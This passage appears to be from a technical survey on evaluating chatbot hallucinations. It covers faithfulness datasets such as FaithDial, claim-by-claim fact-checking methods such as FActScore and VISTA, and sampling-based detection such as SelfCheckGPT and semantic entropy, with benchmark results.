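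In one conversation, a user who is terrified of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply begins "I absolutely love to surf". The edited reply says that a bot cannot surf, expresses sympathy about the sharks and describes how surfers ride a wave. Strictly speaking, the passage about surfing doesn't support the statement about being a bot either. FaithDial in effect exempts such admissions from its definition, which seems sensible.

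Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful. In the original dataset, the figure was 20.9%.

The team also used the repaired data to train a detector. They trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classification, on about 14,000 hallucinated replies and 20,000 faithful ones, then tested it on BEGIN without further training. It scored 71.6, compared with 58.8 for the same model trained on DECODE, a dataset of contradictions in dialogue. The study's abstract reports this 12.8-point difference as a gain in F1, although its results table labels the scores as accuracy. DECODE was the weakest of the three alternatives, and the gain over MNLI, a general entailment dataset, was 10.5 points.

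Training on FaithDial also improved chatbots. Human raters found hallucination in 55.8% of replies from a T5 chatbot trained on the original conversations and in 23.2% of replies from one trained on FaithDial. The new detector flagged only 4.3% of the second chatbot's replies. For the best chatbot in the study, it flagged 1.4%, while the raters found hallucination in 19.9%. The raters saw samples of 200 replies per chatbot, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The detector seems to have missed most of the remaining hallucinations, so its very low rates are unreliable.

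### When the chatbot stops listening

In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, that training on FaithDial teaches chatbots to ignore the conversation. They gave GODEL-base, a chatbot trained on the dataset, the grounding text with less and less of the conversation. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the reference replies, fell from 15.5 with the full conversation to 14.3 with only the last turn. With no conversation at all, not even the user's question, the score was still 13.1, and FaithDial's detector found no hallucination in any reply.

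They then built a test in which the conversation matters. Each of its 1,080 examples has a grounding text with one relevant fact and one distracting fact, and comes in a hard and an easy version. In a hard version, the user might mention early on that their favourite colour is red, and later ask which fruit is that colour. The easy version asks which fruit is typically red. Human labellers judged whether each reply properly answered the user.

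| Chatbot | Preparation | Correct, easy version | Correct, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base | Trained on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL-base | Trained on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | Three examples in the prompt | 26% | 13% |
| Mixtral | Three examples in the prompt | 71% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | Three examples in the prompt | 66% | 56% |

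On both versions, about half of FLAN-base's replies repeated or lightly paraphrased the whole grounding text, including the irrelevant part. FaithDial's detector flagged fewer than 2% of FLAN-base's replies. Yet it flagged 16% of the correct replies that people wrote for the test, probably because a good answer to the hard questions uses something from the conversation that isn't in the grounding text.

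The results for Llama-2-7B support only part of the objection. Training on FaithDial clearly encouraged copying. After training, the model recited the whole text or the irrelevant fact in just over half its replies, compared with 12% or fewer when it had only examples in the prompt. But it also gave more correct replies after training, largely because severe errors on the hard version fell from 32% to 1%. The trained chatbots also did badly on the easy version, where the last question contained everything they needed, so forgetting earlier turns was not their only problem.

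Anyone labelling attribution should therefore read the whole conversation and record separately whether the reply answers the user. A judge model can help. In the CHARP study, GPT-4 Turbo sorted Llama-2-7B's replies into correct answers and types of error. It agreed with the human labellers at a kappa of 0.88 or higher, though it sometimes confused less serious errors with severe hallucination.

### Supported and true

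Even a perfect attribution check would not establish whether a reply is true. If a typing error had changed 2006 to 2005 in the Pluto grounding text, the chatbot's date of 2005 would match the text but still be false.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the grounding text | Pluto takes about 248 years to orbit the Sun | The IAU reclassified Pluto in 2005, if the text contains the typing error |
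| Not supported by the grounding text | The vote took place in Prague | The vote took place in Vienna |

Used as a test of truth, an attribution check gives the right answer for the orbit and Vienna, and the wrong answer for the misprinted date and Prague. Scoring each claim separately makes it easier to see whether the given knowledge supports it (the row), but only outside evidence can establish whether it is true (the column).

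Faithfulness to the supplied text matters more when that text is authoritative. A company's refund policy largely settles what the company has promised, so an unsupported addition is a serious fault even if it sounds reasonable. A web page retrieved by a search system has no such authority. Evaluators who use retrieved pages should check some of them for errors and slant before trusting a high faithfulness score, because a faithful reply can repeat both.

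In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination and factual accuracy need separate tests because they have different standards. Factual accuracy requires an outside authority, which may be disputed and has to keep up with events. They define hallucination by what the model had access to, which is the input for intrinsic hallucination and the training data for extrinsic hallucination. This is a considerable change from the 2022 survey, also led by Ji, which measured both kinds against the source.

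Under the new definition, a false answer is not always a hallucination. In one of the study's examples, a model asked about the latest Summer Olympics might name Tokyo if its training data ended before the 2024 Games in Paris. That answer would be out of date but consistent with everything the model had learned.

The remedies differ too, because a model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less even if its knowledge is no better. Bang and colleagues saw this when they tested models from 2024 on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the questions and gave wrong or unverifiable answers to 26.8% of the rest. GPT-4o declined only 4.1% and gave wrong or unverifiable answers to 45.2% of the rest. But GPT-4o answered 52.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 31.6% for Llama.

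That is a good reason to report the two results separately. The definition is harder to apply, because most evaluators cannot inspect a model's training data. The study used Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that developers had included it in the training data. This meant comparing answers with an encyclopedia, which is also a common way to test factual accuracy.

### Conclusions the text does not state

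The two-by-two table treats support as yes or no, but many useful replies draw conclusions from a text. Suppose a shop's policy requires customers to be over 21 or come with an adult, and a chatbot adds that this helps keep the shop's products away from underage customers. The policy doesn't mention that purpose, but few people would call the remark a hallucination.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, call such remarks *cognitive statements*. These include inferences, explanations and evaluations, while *factual statements* restate what the text contains. To judge cognitive statements, they borrowed from the way courts treat circumstantial evidence, and arranged three tests in order of strictness:

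1. Could someone reasonably believe the statement? If not, it is *misleading*.
2. Can a reader derive it logically from the text? If not, it is *speculative*.
3. Is it the only reasonable interpretation? If not, it is *reliable*, and if so, it is *unequivocal*.

Checked against the Pluto text, the claim "Pluto lost its status because its orbit takes so long" is misleading. "The objectors will probably ask for another vote" is speculative because the text contains nothing about their plans. "The definition was controversial" is reliable, although people could disagree about how many objectors make a controversy.

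Labellers agreed on 96.2% of statements when they answered the questions one at a time, compared with 91.5% when they chose directly among the four categories. Tang and colleagues suggest that the threshold should depend on the use, with a fictional character needing to pass only the first test, an ordinary assistant the first two, and a system giving medical or legal judgements all three.

They applied the tests to 2,516 sentences from conversations generated by GPT-4. Annotators found no support in the text for 13.9% of the factual statements, and counted 64.8% of the cognitive statements as hallucinations. The 64.8% figure depends heavily on the threshold, because 62.2% were speculative and only 2.6% were misleading. By the standard suggested for fictional characters, the cognitive statements did better than the factual ones.

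The same high rate complicates the detector scores. So many cognitive statements count as hallucinations that a detector flagging all of them would score an F1 of about 79. RAGTruth, a detector trained on human-labelled replies from retrieval systems, fell from 45.3 on factual hallucinations to 11.2 on cognitive ones, while GPT-4 with a simple prompt rose from 46.8 to 66.0. The team's own small detector scored 73.8. Only their more expensive method, which gives GPT-4 worked examples and takes a majority vote over five attempts, did better than flagging everything, with 81.9.

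### Grounding scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are designed to prevent a chatbot from earning a high score by copying. In FACTS Grounding, a model receives a document and a request, and must answer from the document. Judge models first check whether the reply adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if not, then check whether the document fully supports it (Google DeepMind, 2024). The original version averaged the verdicts of three judge models from different companies. The first check would catch the uncooperative replies that CTRL produced, but the score still measures whether the document supports a reply, not whether the reply is true.

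Google DeepMind (2025) released an updated version that December as part of a wider set of tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the accompanying paper, gives these scores for grounding and for factual questions that models had to answer from learned knowledge:

| Model | Grounding | Learned knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
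| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored considerably higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on learned knowledge but about five points lower on grounding. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on learned knowledge but 33 points apart on grounding. More learned knowledge evidently does not make a model keep to a document, which supports testing the two separately. The grounding score alone does not show whether o3 added unsupported material or failed to answer the requests properly.

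According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test by March 2026 with a score of 76.17%, which means it still failed nearly a quarter of the examples. Its score was only about two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's from December, which had a margin of error of two points.

The software company Vectara runs another leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate when working from a supplied text. It has replaced its original dataset with a larger, harder one designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judging method is also changing. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a system that gives a judge model examples of hallucinations labelled by people before asking it to assess new replies. A model's rate can therefore change between versions of a leaderboard even if the model has not.

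## Checking each claim against outside evidence

An evaluator needs evidence from outside the grounding text to tell whether Prague or Vienna is correct. The evaluator first has to split the reply into separate claims, since one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

The usual way of scoring such a check comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into claims, and paid freelancers to look up every claim in the English Wikipedia. The score for a reply is

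FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

and a system's score is the average over the replies in which it did not decline to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it writes, 71.5%. Marking whole sentences would have lost a good deal of this detail, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The Pluto reply makes four claims. The grounding text supports two of them, the reclassification and the length of the orbit, so the reply scores 50% against that text. Outside sources support those two and the claim about Prague, so it scores 75% against those sources. The reply's omission of the objectors changes neither score, because the scores count only claims that the reply makes. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a well-supported biography of Mary I of England that leaves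 out how she returned to the line of succession.

Adding a sentence about the objectors would raise the scores to 60% and 80%. But a sentence about Pluto's diameter would raise the second score by as much. A reply that described only the orbit would score 100% on both.

Biographies contain little except facts. Conversation is messier, and checking it takes six steps:

1. Drop the sentences that need no factual judgement.
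2. Split the rest into claims.
3. Replace pronouns and other references, using the conversation.
4. Retrieve evidence.
5. Label each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
6. Combine the labels into a score.

### Dropping sentences that need no check

If the evaluator keeps "I still find that strange!" as a fifth claim, no source will support it, and the Pluto scores fall to 40% and 60%. The remark misleads nobody, so the drop is a result of the evaluator's procedure.

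To find out how common such sentences are, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, built a dataset called DDFC from the conversations in FaithDial. Three crowdworkers read each sentence and answered up to three questions about it. A sentence needed checking only if it did more than agree, disagree or give feedback, provided new information, and contained something other than the speaker's own opinion, experience or feeling.

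Of the 1,317 sentences, 40% gave objective information, 41% gave opinions or experiences, 8% made suggestions, and 11% gave agreement or feedback. So about 60% didn't need checking, at least in conversations whose writers were told to be engaging.

After training on 1,000 of the sentences, Llama 2 7B correctly classified 88% of the other 317 by whether they needed checking. GPT-4, without that training, got 58% right, about what a program would score by exempting every sentence. The trained model flagged some sentences that didn't need checking, such as a speaker's account of their own back pain, and exempted some that did, such as "That means a bigger crowd."

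A filter that works on whole sentences has a further problem. The crowdworkers filed one sentence under opinion although it contained the words "bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world". Dropping that sentence would drop a checkable claim along with the opinion. Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research, avoids this by rewriting a mixed sentence so that only the checkable part remains. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe it and compare it with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

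| Extractor | Factual sentences it took claims from | Non-factual sentences it left alone | Claims that followed from the source sentence and its context | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 99.0% | 12,406 |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 7,420 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 96.6% | 22,786 |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 89.1% | 27,717 |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without facts, and they extracted claims from nearly all such sentences. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that this can unfairly penalise a model for giving examples or hypothetical cases, which no source will confirm. VeriScore instead skipped about a third of the factual sentences, so any errors in them would go unchecked. Claimify looks like the best compromise, although its designers ran the comparison themselves, using one dataset and one model, GPT-4o.

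### Splitting the rest into claims

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, so a score of 70% from one extractor isn't comparable with 70% from another. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields two claims, but could be split further to include "California exists". They note that finer splitting has not consistently improved fact-checking.

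Some bad splits are easy to spot. In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model to split chatbot replies. The model broke one sentence about British television into fragments such as "BBC One Scotland", which nobody can verify. Another split produced both "Fred Schaus served as the sports director" and "Fred Schaus served as the sports director of the Los Angeles Lakers". Duplicates like these make one fact count twice. If a splitter listed Pluto's reclassification twice, the score against the grounding text would rise from 50% to 60%.

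A lost detail does more damage and is harder to notice. Suppose the splitter turns "The IAU reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2005" into "The IAU reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet". The false date is gone, the three remaining claims are all true, and the reply scores 100% when checked against outside evidence.

A lost detail can also make a true statement look false. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith, a guest on a podcast episode about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. A search for the bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the checker would mark an accurate sentence wrong.

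The simplest safeguard is to compare a sample of the claims with the original reply and look for missing dates, numbers and conditions. Two people checked 100 of the FineDialFact splits this way, scoring good ones 1 and acceptable ones 0.5, and the average score was 0.88.

### Replacing pronouns and references

"They voted on it there" is clear in a conversation about the IAU and Pluto but useless as a search query. Claims made in conversation often contain pronouns like these. Gupta, Wu and colleagues, in *DialFact*, collected 22,245 conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, found a pronoun in 42% of those they used.

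Park and Zubiaga had a program propose earlier phrases that each pronoun in a claim might refer to, and a language model choose one. Rewriting the claims this way improved retrieval slightly, raising the share of the known evidence in the top passage from 53.5% to 55.5%. But the final verdicts got worse, with the average F1 across the three labels falling from 22.6 to 20.7 out of 100. If the model chooses the wrong phrase, the claim changes, and the checker then gives a verdict on something the chatbot never said.

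Their remedy is to accept a rewrite only if it passes a test of meaning:

gate score = 0.4 × entailment + 0.2 × similarity + 0.4 × (1 − contradiction)

An entailment model compares the rewrite with the original claim in its conversation, in both directions. The formula uses the lower entailment probability and the higher contradiction probability, so a rewrite that adds or loses meaning scores low. Similarity is measured between the two wordings. With a threshold of 0.70, the gate accepted 47% of the rewrites, and the average F1 rose to 23.2.

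That is a very small gain over leaving the pronouns unchanged. When Park and Zubiaga gave the same checker evidence that people had selected, it scored 61.1 on the original claims, compared with 22.6 when it had only the top retrieved passage. On this dataset, at least, better retrieval would help far more than changing the pronouns.

Claimify discards a sentence if the conversation doesn't make clear what a word refers to, such as "they" in "They will update the policy next year". An evaluator who does the same should report the number of discarded sentences, because otherwise a chatbot could improve its score by being vague.

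To test whether an extracted claim has enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest checking it twice, once as extracted and once with all available context added, and seeing whether the verdict changes. When they used Google searches, the verdict changed for between 11.5% and 13.0% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of those changes may only reflect different search results. Matching verdicts can also mislead. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might be supported by a page about a John Miller who designed buildings, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Reviewers should therefore check the evidence as well as the verdicts.

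### Retrieving evidence

The evidence can come from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, a collection of documents or the live web. A fixed copy lets other people repeat the check exactly. The web covers more, but its contents change and many of its pages are wrong. The judge model in the HalluHard benchmark searches the live web.

Missing evidence is the most common difficulty. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's claims that the freelancers had marked as not supported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked that way because Wikipedia didn't mention what they claimed. For example, the system had listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. An omission is decent evidence against a claim when a page ought to include the information, such as an actor's notable films, but poor evidence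 when the claim concerns a minor event.

Five of the 30 were subjective statements and one was irrelevant. Three were labelling errors, typically because the freelancers had missed evidence outside the person's own page. For example, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own page does not mention the job.

The last case was a conflict within Wikipedia. A table credited the film *Kick* with one award for a debut director, while the text mentioned several. FActScore relies on its source being consistent, and Min and colleagues warn against using it with sources that often contradict themselves. Sources can also conflict with each other, as in the Pluto vote. A checker that retrieved only Pearson's article would accept that 411 people voted on the definition of a planet, while one that retrieved the IAU's press release would not. The press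 release deserves more weight because the IAU ran the vote. When no source has such authority, reporting that the sources conflict is more useful than counting web pages, since many copy one another.

Outdated evidence can make a correct claim look false. Park and Zubiaga used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2019 to match the one behind DialFact. That copy would contradict the statement that Paris hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, because the most recent Games at that time were in Rio de Janeiro. A claim about the 2026 congressional hearing on Pluto would be unverifiable. Recording the dates of both the evidence and the reply makes these cases easy to find.

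### Labelling the claims

FineDialFact measures how well models check claims against evidence. Chen and colleagues combined replies from several language models with human ones and split them into individual claims. Two people chose evidence from Wikipedia and labelled each claim, and a third settled disagreements. Half of the 1,000 claims come from HybriDialogue, a collection of information-seeking conversations, and half from OpenDialKG, which covers films, books, sport and music. The annotators labelled 381 claims as supported, 97 as contradicted and 522 as "not enough information".

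GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got the best F1 scores when the researchers gave it worked examples with reasoning, reaching 0.75 on HybriDialogue and 0.86 on OpenDialKG. (The conference version, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), gives 0.74 for HybriDialogue.) The HybriDialogue score may understate the model's performance, because some of its "errors" are probably cases on which careful people differ. Its agreement with the final labels on that dataset, measured by kappa, was 0.65, while the two annotators agreed with each other at only 0.62.

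In one such case, a reply gave the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while Wikipedia gives 80,698. The official label is "refutes". Qwen3-32B agreed when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, but when they also gave it worked examples, it accepted the figure as reasonable rounding, as many football fans would. The instructions for labellers and models need a rule on rounding. Under a strict rule, the Pluto reply's figure would be acceptable only because of the word "about".

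A good overall score is also weak evidence that an individual verdict is correct. One of Min and colleagues' automatic checkers was better than another at judging single claims but worse at estimating a system's average, because most of its mistakes were wrongly labelling claims "supported", while the other checker's mistakes tended to cancel out. *Better Scores, Worse Grounding* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that further training raised the average F1 of fact-checkers in all 18 of its comparisons, yet checkers then mislabelled some claims they had labelled correctly before.

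### VISTA and four kinds of unverifiable claim

FineDialFact's third label combines very different things. An opinion gets "not enough information", and so does an invented battle. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, separate them. Their method first marks each claim as verified or unverifiable, then sorts the unverifiable ones into four categories:

- **Out of scope:** opinions and experiences, such as a favourite painter.
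- **Contradicted:** claims that the reference text or an earlier verified claim refutes.
- **Lacking evidence:** factual claims that the available sources do not settle.
- **Abstention:** admissions of uncertainty and refusals to answer.

The category names differ from the usual three labels because "contradicted" here counts as a kind of "unverifiable". The Pluto reply would have two verified claims, a contradicted date, a claim about Prague that lacks evidence, and a closing remark that is out of scope. The Prague claim lacks evidence because Lewis and colleagues check replies only against a retrieved document. The same procedure would work with wider evidence.

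VISTA uses earlier turns of the conversation in two ways. The model that splits a reply into claims receives those turns, so it can replace pronouns and state facts that a sentence assumes. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts the claim about embroidery as well as the admission. VISTA also keeps a running list of verified and out-of-scope claims, which it uses as extra evidence in later turns. In one conversation, the chatbot confirms early on that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. When it later compares Presley with Michael Jackson, the document retrieved for that turn covers only Jackson, so the support for the claim about Presley comes from the list. The list could also carry a mistake forward, because a false claim that was wrongly verified would count as evidence if the chatbot repeated it.

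Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA with eight models doing the checking, against FActScore and against a judge model that assessed each reply in one pass. The four benchmarks were BEGIN, FaithDial, FADE and AIS, a set of answers labelled for whether an identified source supports them. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that VISTA, FActScore and the single judge classified correctly, in that order:

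| Checking model | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 / 59 / 57 | 87 / 71 / 70 | 80 / 67 / 65 | 63 / 60 / 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63 / 57 / 57 | 83 / 66 / 70 | 80 / 63 / 60 | 64 / 56 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 / 59 / 53 | 85 / 60 / 71 | 82 / 64 / 55 | 65 / 58 / 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 / 56 / 56 | 77 / 53 / 79 | 72 / 55 / 73 | 65 / 57 / 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 / 52 / 52 | 74 / 54 / 61 | 65 / 55 / 48 | 62 / 55 / 45 |
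| Qwen3 32B | 64 / 53 / 46 | 81 / 64 / 47 | 76 / 58 / 36 | 65 / 57 / 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64 / 56 / 53 | 81 / 64 / 70 | 75 / 58 / 56 | 65 / 56 / 57 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 / 53 / 49 | 72 / 54 / 57 | 72 / 48 / 46 | 66 / 46 / 42 |

VISTA beat FActScore in all 32 comparisons and the single judge in 30. Both exceptions were with Llama 70B. VISTA's advantage was often largest with smaller models, but it never scored above 66% on AIS or FADE.

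The benchmarks' own labels may be part of the reason. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 of the replies claim by claim and disagreed with the original label for 26% of them, usually because they found something unverifiable in a reply that the benchmark had passed. With GPT-5 or DeepSeek, VISTA matched 93% of the students' labels for whole replies, but calling every reply unverifiable would have matched 83%. With GPT-5, it scored 82% on individual claims, which is more impressive because always choosing the most common label would have scored 47%.

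Lewis and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using DeepSeek on FaithDial. Leaving the earlier turns out of the splitting step lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, and leaving out the worked examples lowered it to 70%. Removing the running list made no difference, probably because few FaithDial replies depend on earlier turns.

The list did help in a separate test of 500 conversations, half of which contained a self-contradiction, although the standard version of VISTA did badly there. In one example, a speaker's brother lives out of town according to one claim and in the city according to another. Both claims could be true if the speaker had two brothers, and only the conversation rules that out. Giving GPT-5 the full conversation when it verified and sorted the claims raised F1 from 25 to 86, but a single GPT-5 judge did slightly better, with 89. A strong judge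 that reads the whole conversation may therefore be enough to catch contradictions between turns.

### Whether an unverifiable claim is an error

The final score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats unverifiable claims. FineDialFact's labels give a score of 38% if every unverifiable claim counts as an error, as in FActScore. If the evaluator leaves those claims out and calculates supported claims as a share of supported and contradicted ones, the same labels give 80%.

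There is a good case for the strict rule, which counts unsupported claims as errors even if nothing contradicts them. Users usually can't tell when a detail is unsupported. Penalizing only contradicted claims would also favor inventions about obscure subjects, because a false detail about a little-known village is much harder to refute than one about Paris. In *TEA-Bench*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a strict rule to chatbots that give emotional support. They count a factual claim as hallucinated if it can't be traced to the user or to a tool such as a map or weather service, but exempt common sense and general advice. All nine models they tested did better with access to the tools. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of factual content that counted as hallucinated fell from 65% to 21%. The strict rule rewarded the models for looking things up, which is what a distressed person needs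 when asking about somewhere to go this evening.

A claim may also be unverifiable because there is little evidence available, even if it is true, as with the claims about Prague and Arbore's job at the newspaper. A strict rule that counts unverified claims as false will penalise accurate replies most heavily on subjects that Wikipedia covers badly. It will also count opinions and admissions of ignorance as false. Of the 470 claims that the students in the VISTA study did not mark as verified, 227 were out of scope and 22 were abstentions, while sources contradicted only eight. Penalising "I don't know" also encourages models to guess.

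*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, considers how a reply presents a claim. It faults a system for presenting a matter as settled or verified when the evidence leaves it open, even if the claim may turn out to be true. It accepts a clearly signalled hypothesis. This seems fairer than faulting every claim the evidence leaves open or accepting them all, but two labellers may disagree about a reply's tone.

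It is usually better to remove opinions and abstentions, then publish the shares of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims separately. *Fine-Refine* (2026) partly does this by reporting the proportion of claims with not enough information alongside its fact score. If someone needs a single number, the treatment of unverifiable claims should depend on the chatbot's use. Counting them as wrong suits a chatbot that explains a refund policy, but an unsupported detail in a general answer calls for another search before anyone marks it wrong.

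### True claims that make a false whole

Adding up separate verdicts assumes that a reply is true if each of its claims is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show how this assumption can fail. They asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but for different people: a swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and another Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. The biography received a FActScore of 100% even though it combined the two into a man who never existed.

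D-FActScore, a revised version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. The score for a biography that merged three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. For two open models from 2023, the revised scores were 8% to 16% lower than the original scores.

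The order of events can mislead in a similar way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o-mini write them up as continuous stories. In their example, Mike's violence leads Amy to leave him, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence. They measured how often a method scored a faithful summary above a shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and GPT-4o-mini, given each summary whole, reached 64.2%. The false information in the shuffled stories is the sequence of events, which is lost when the stories are split into claims. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks both the events and their order, and improves on other claim-by-claim methods, which score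 close to chance, by more than 8%.

After the individual claims have passed, an evaluator can catch many of these faults by rereading the whole reply and asking what a newcomer to the subject would believe. This second reading is most important for catching omissions. *ASSERT* defines a misleading omission as a selectively incomplete reply that creates a material false impression, judged against the reference evidence, and excludes mere incompleteness. Whether a reply about Pluto meets this definition when it leaves out the objectors depends on who is asking. The reply would give a teacher preparing a lesson on how astronomers classify planets a materially wrong idea of how settled the matter is, but it would not mislead someone checking a quiz answer.

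## Detecting errors without a source to check against

Checking every claim takes time, and sometimes no source is available. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. In either case, an evaluator can still look for signs that the model was guessing.

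A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses these probabilities to explain when a model is guessing. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model's choice is little better than a guess. If it writes the sentence again, the profession will probably change.

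### Comparing several samples

SelfCheckGPT looks for such changes, and needs nothing but the chatbot's text. The evaluator sends the same request many more times, with a setting that makes the wording more random, and compares each sentence of the original reply with the new samples. Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples and tried five ways of comparing them:

- **BERTScore** measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample.
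- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer.
- **N-gram** looks for words or short phrases in the sentence that rarely occur in the samples.
- **Entailment** estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- **Prompt** asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

The prompt version gives a "yes" 0, a "no" 1 and any other response 0.5, then takes the average over the N samples:

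score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

Suppose an evaluator asks the Pluto chatbot for the year of the reclassification five more times, and it gives 2006 three times, 2005 once and 2008 once. Four of the five samples contradict the original reply's date of 2005, so that claim scores 0.8. The correct year, 2006, would have scored 0.4, which is better but still high enough to leave doubt.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human labellers judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. On a 100-point measure of how well each approach picked out faulty sentences, the prompt version scored 93, the entailment version 92.5, and GPT-3's own token probabilities at most 88. Random guessing would score 73 because most sentences were faulty, so the results for picking out accurate sentences are more informative. On that task, the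 prompt version scored 67, compared with 27 for random guessing.

The passages averaged eight sentences, so the prompt version needs about 160 judgements per passage on top of the 20 extra samples. Using four samples instead of 20 avoids most of that computation, and it lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Checking against a source is still better if there is one, since replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86.

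The method can also flag true details that a reply could leave out. If the chatbot correctly mentions Prague in one reply but not in the samples, the claim gets a bad score because the samples don't support it.

### Semantic entropy

"2006" and "The IAU reclassified Pluto in 2006" are different strings with the same meaning in answer to the same question. A measure of variation in wording would treat them as disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), avoids this in three steps:

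1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The formula is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the chatbot doesn't reveal its probabilities, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

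The five answers about Pluto form three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers matched and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five differed. The figure of 0.95 is calculated for the question rather than for any one answer, so it is the same whether the original reply gave 2006 or 2005. An evaluator can use it to see that the year needs checking, but not to determine which year is right.

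Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of datasets and open models from 2023, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true.

The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that differ only in precision. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. If one of the three samples giving 2006 for Pluto had said "August 2006", the entropy would rise from 0.95 to 1.33 without any new disagreement. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s"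 and "in the early 20th century", and proposes using the logical relations between answers instead of requiring them to match.

### The same wrong answer every time

If all five samples give the same wrong date, 2005, the entropy and the SelfCheckGPT score for that date are both zero, the best possible score on either method. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that vary with something irrelevant, such as the random seed, so they exclude consistent errors like this one.

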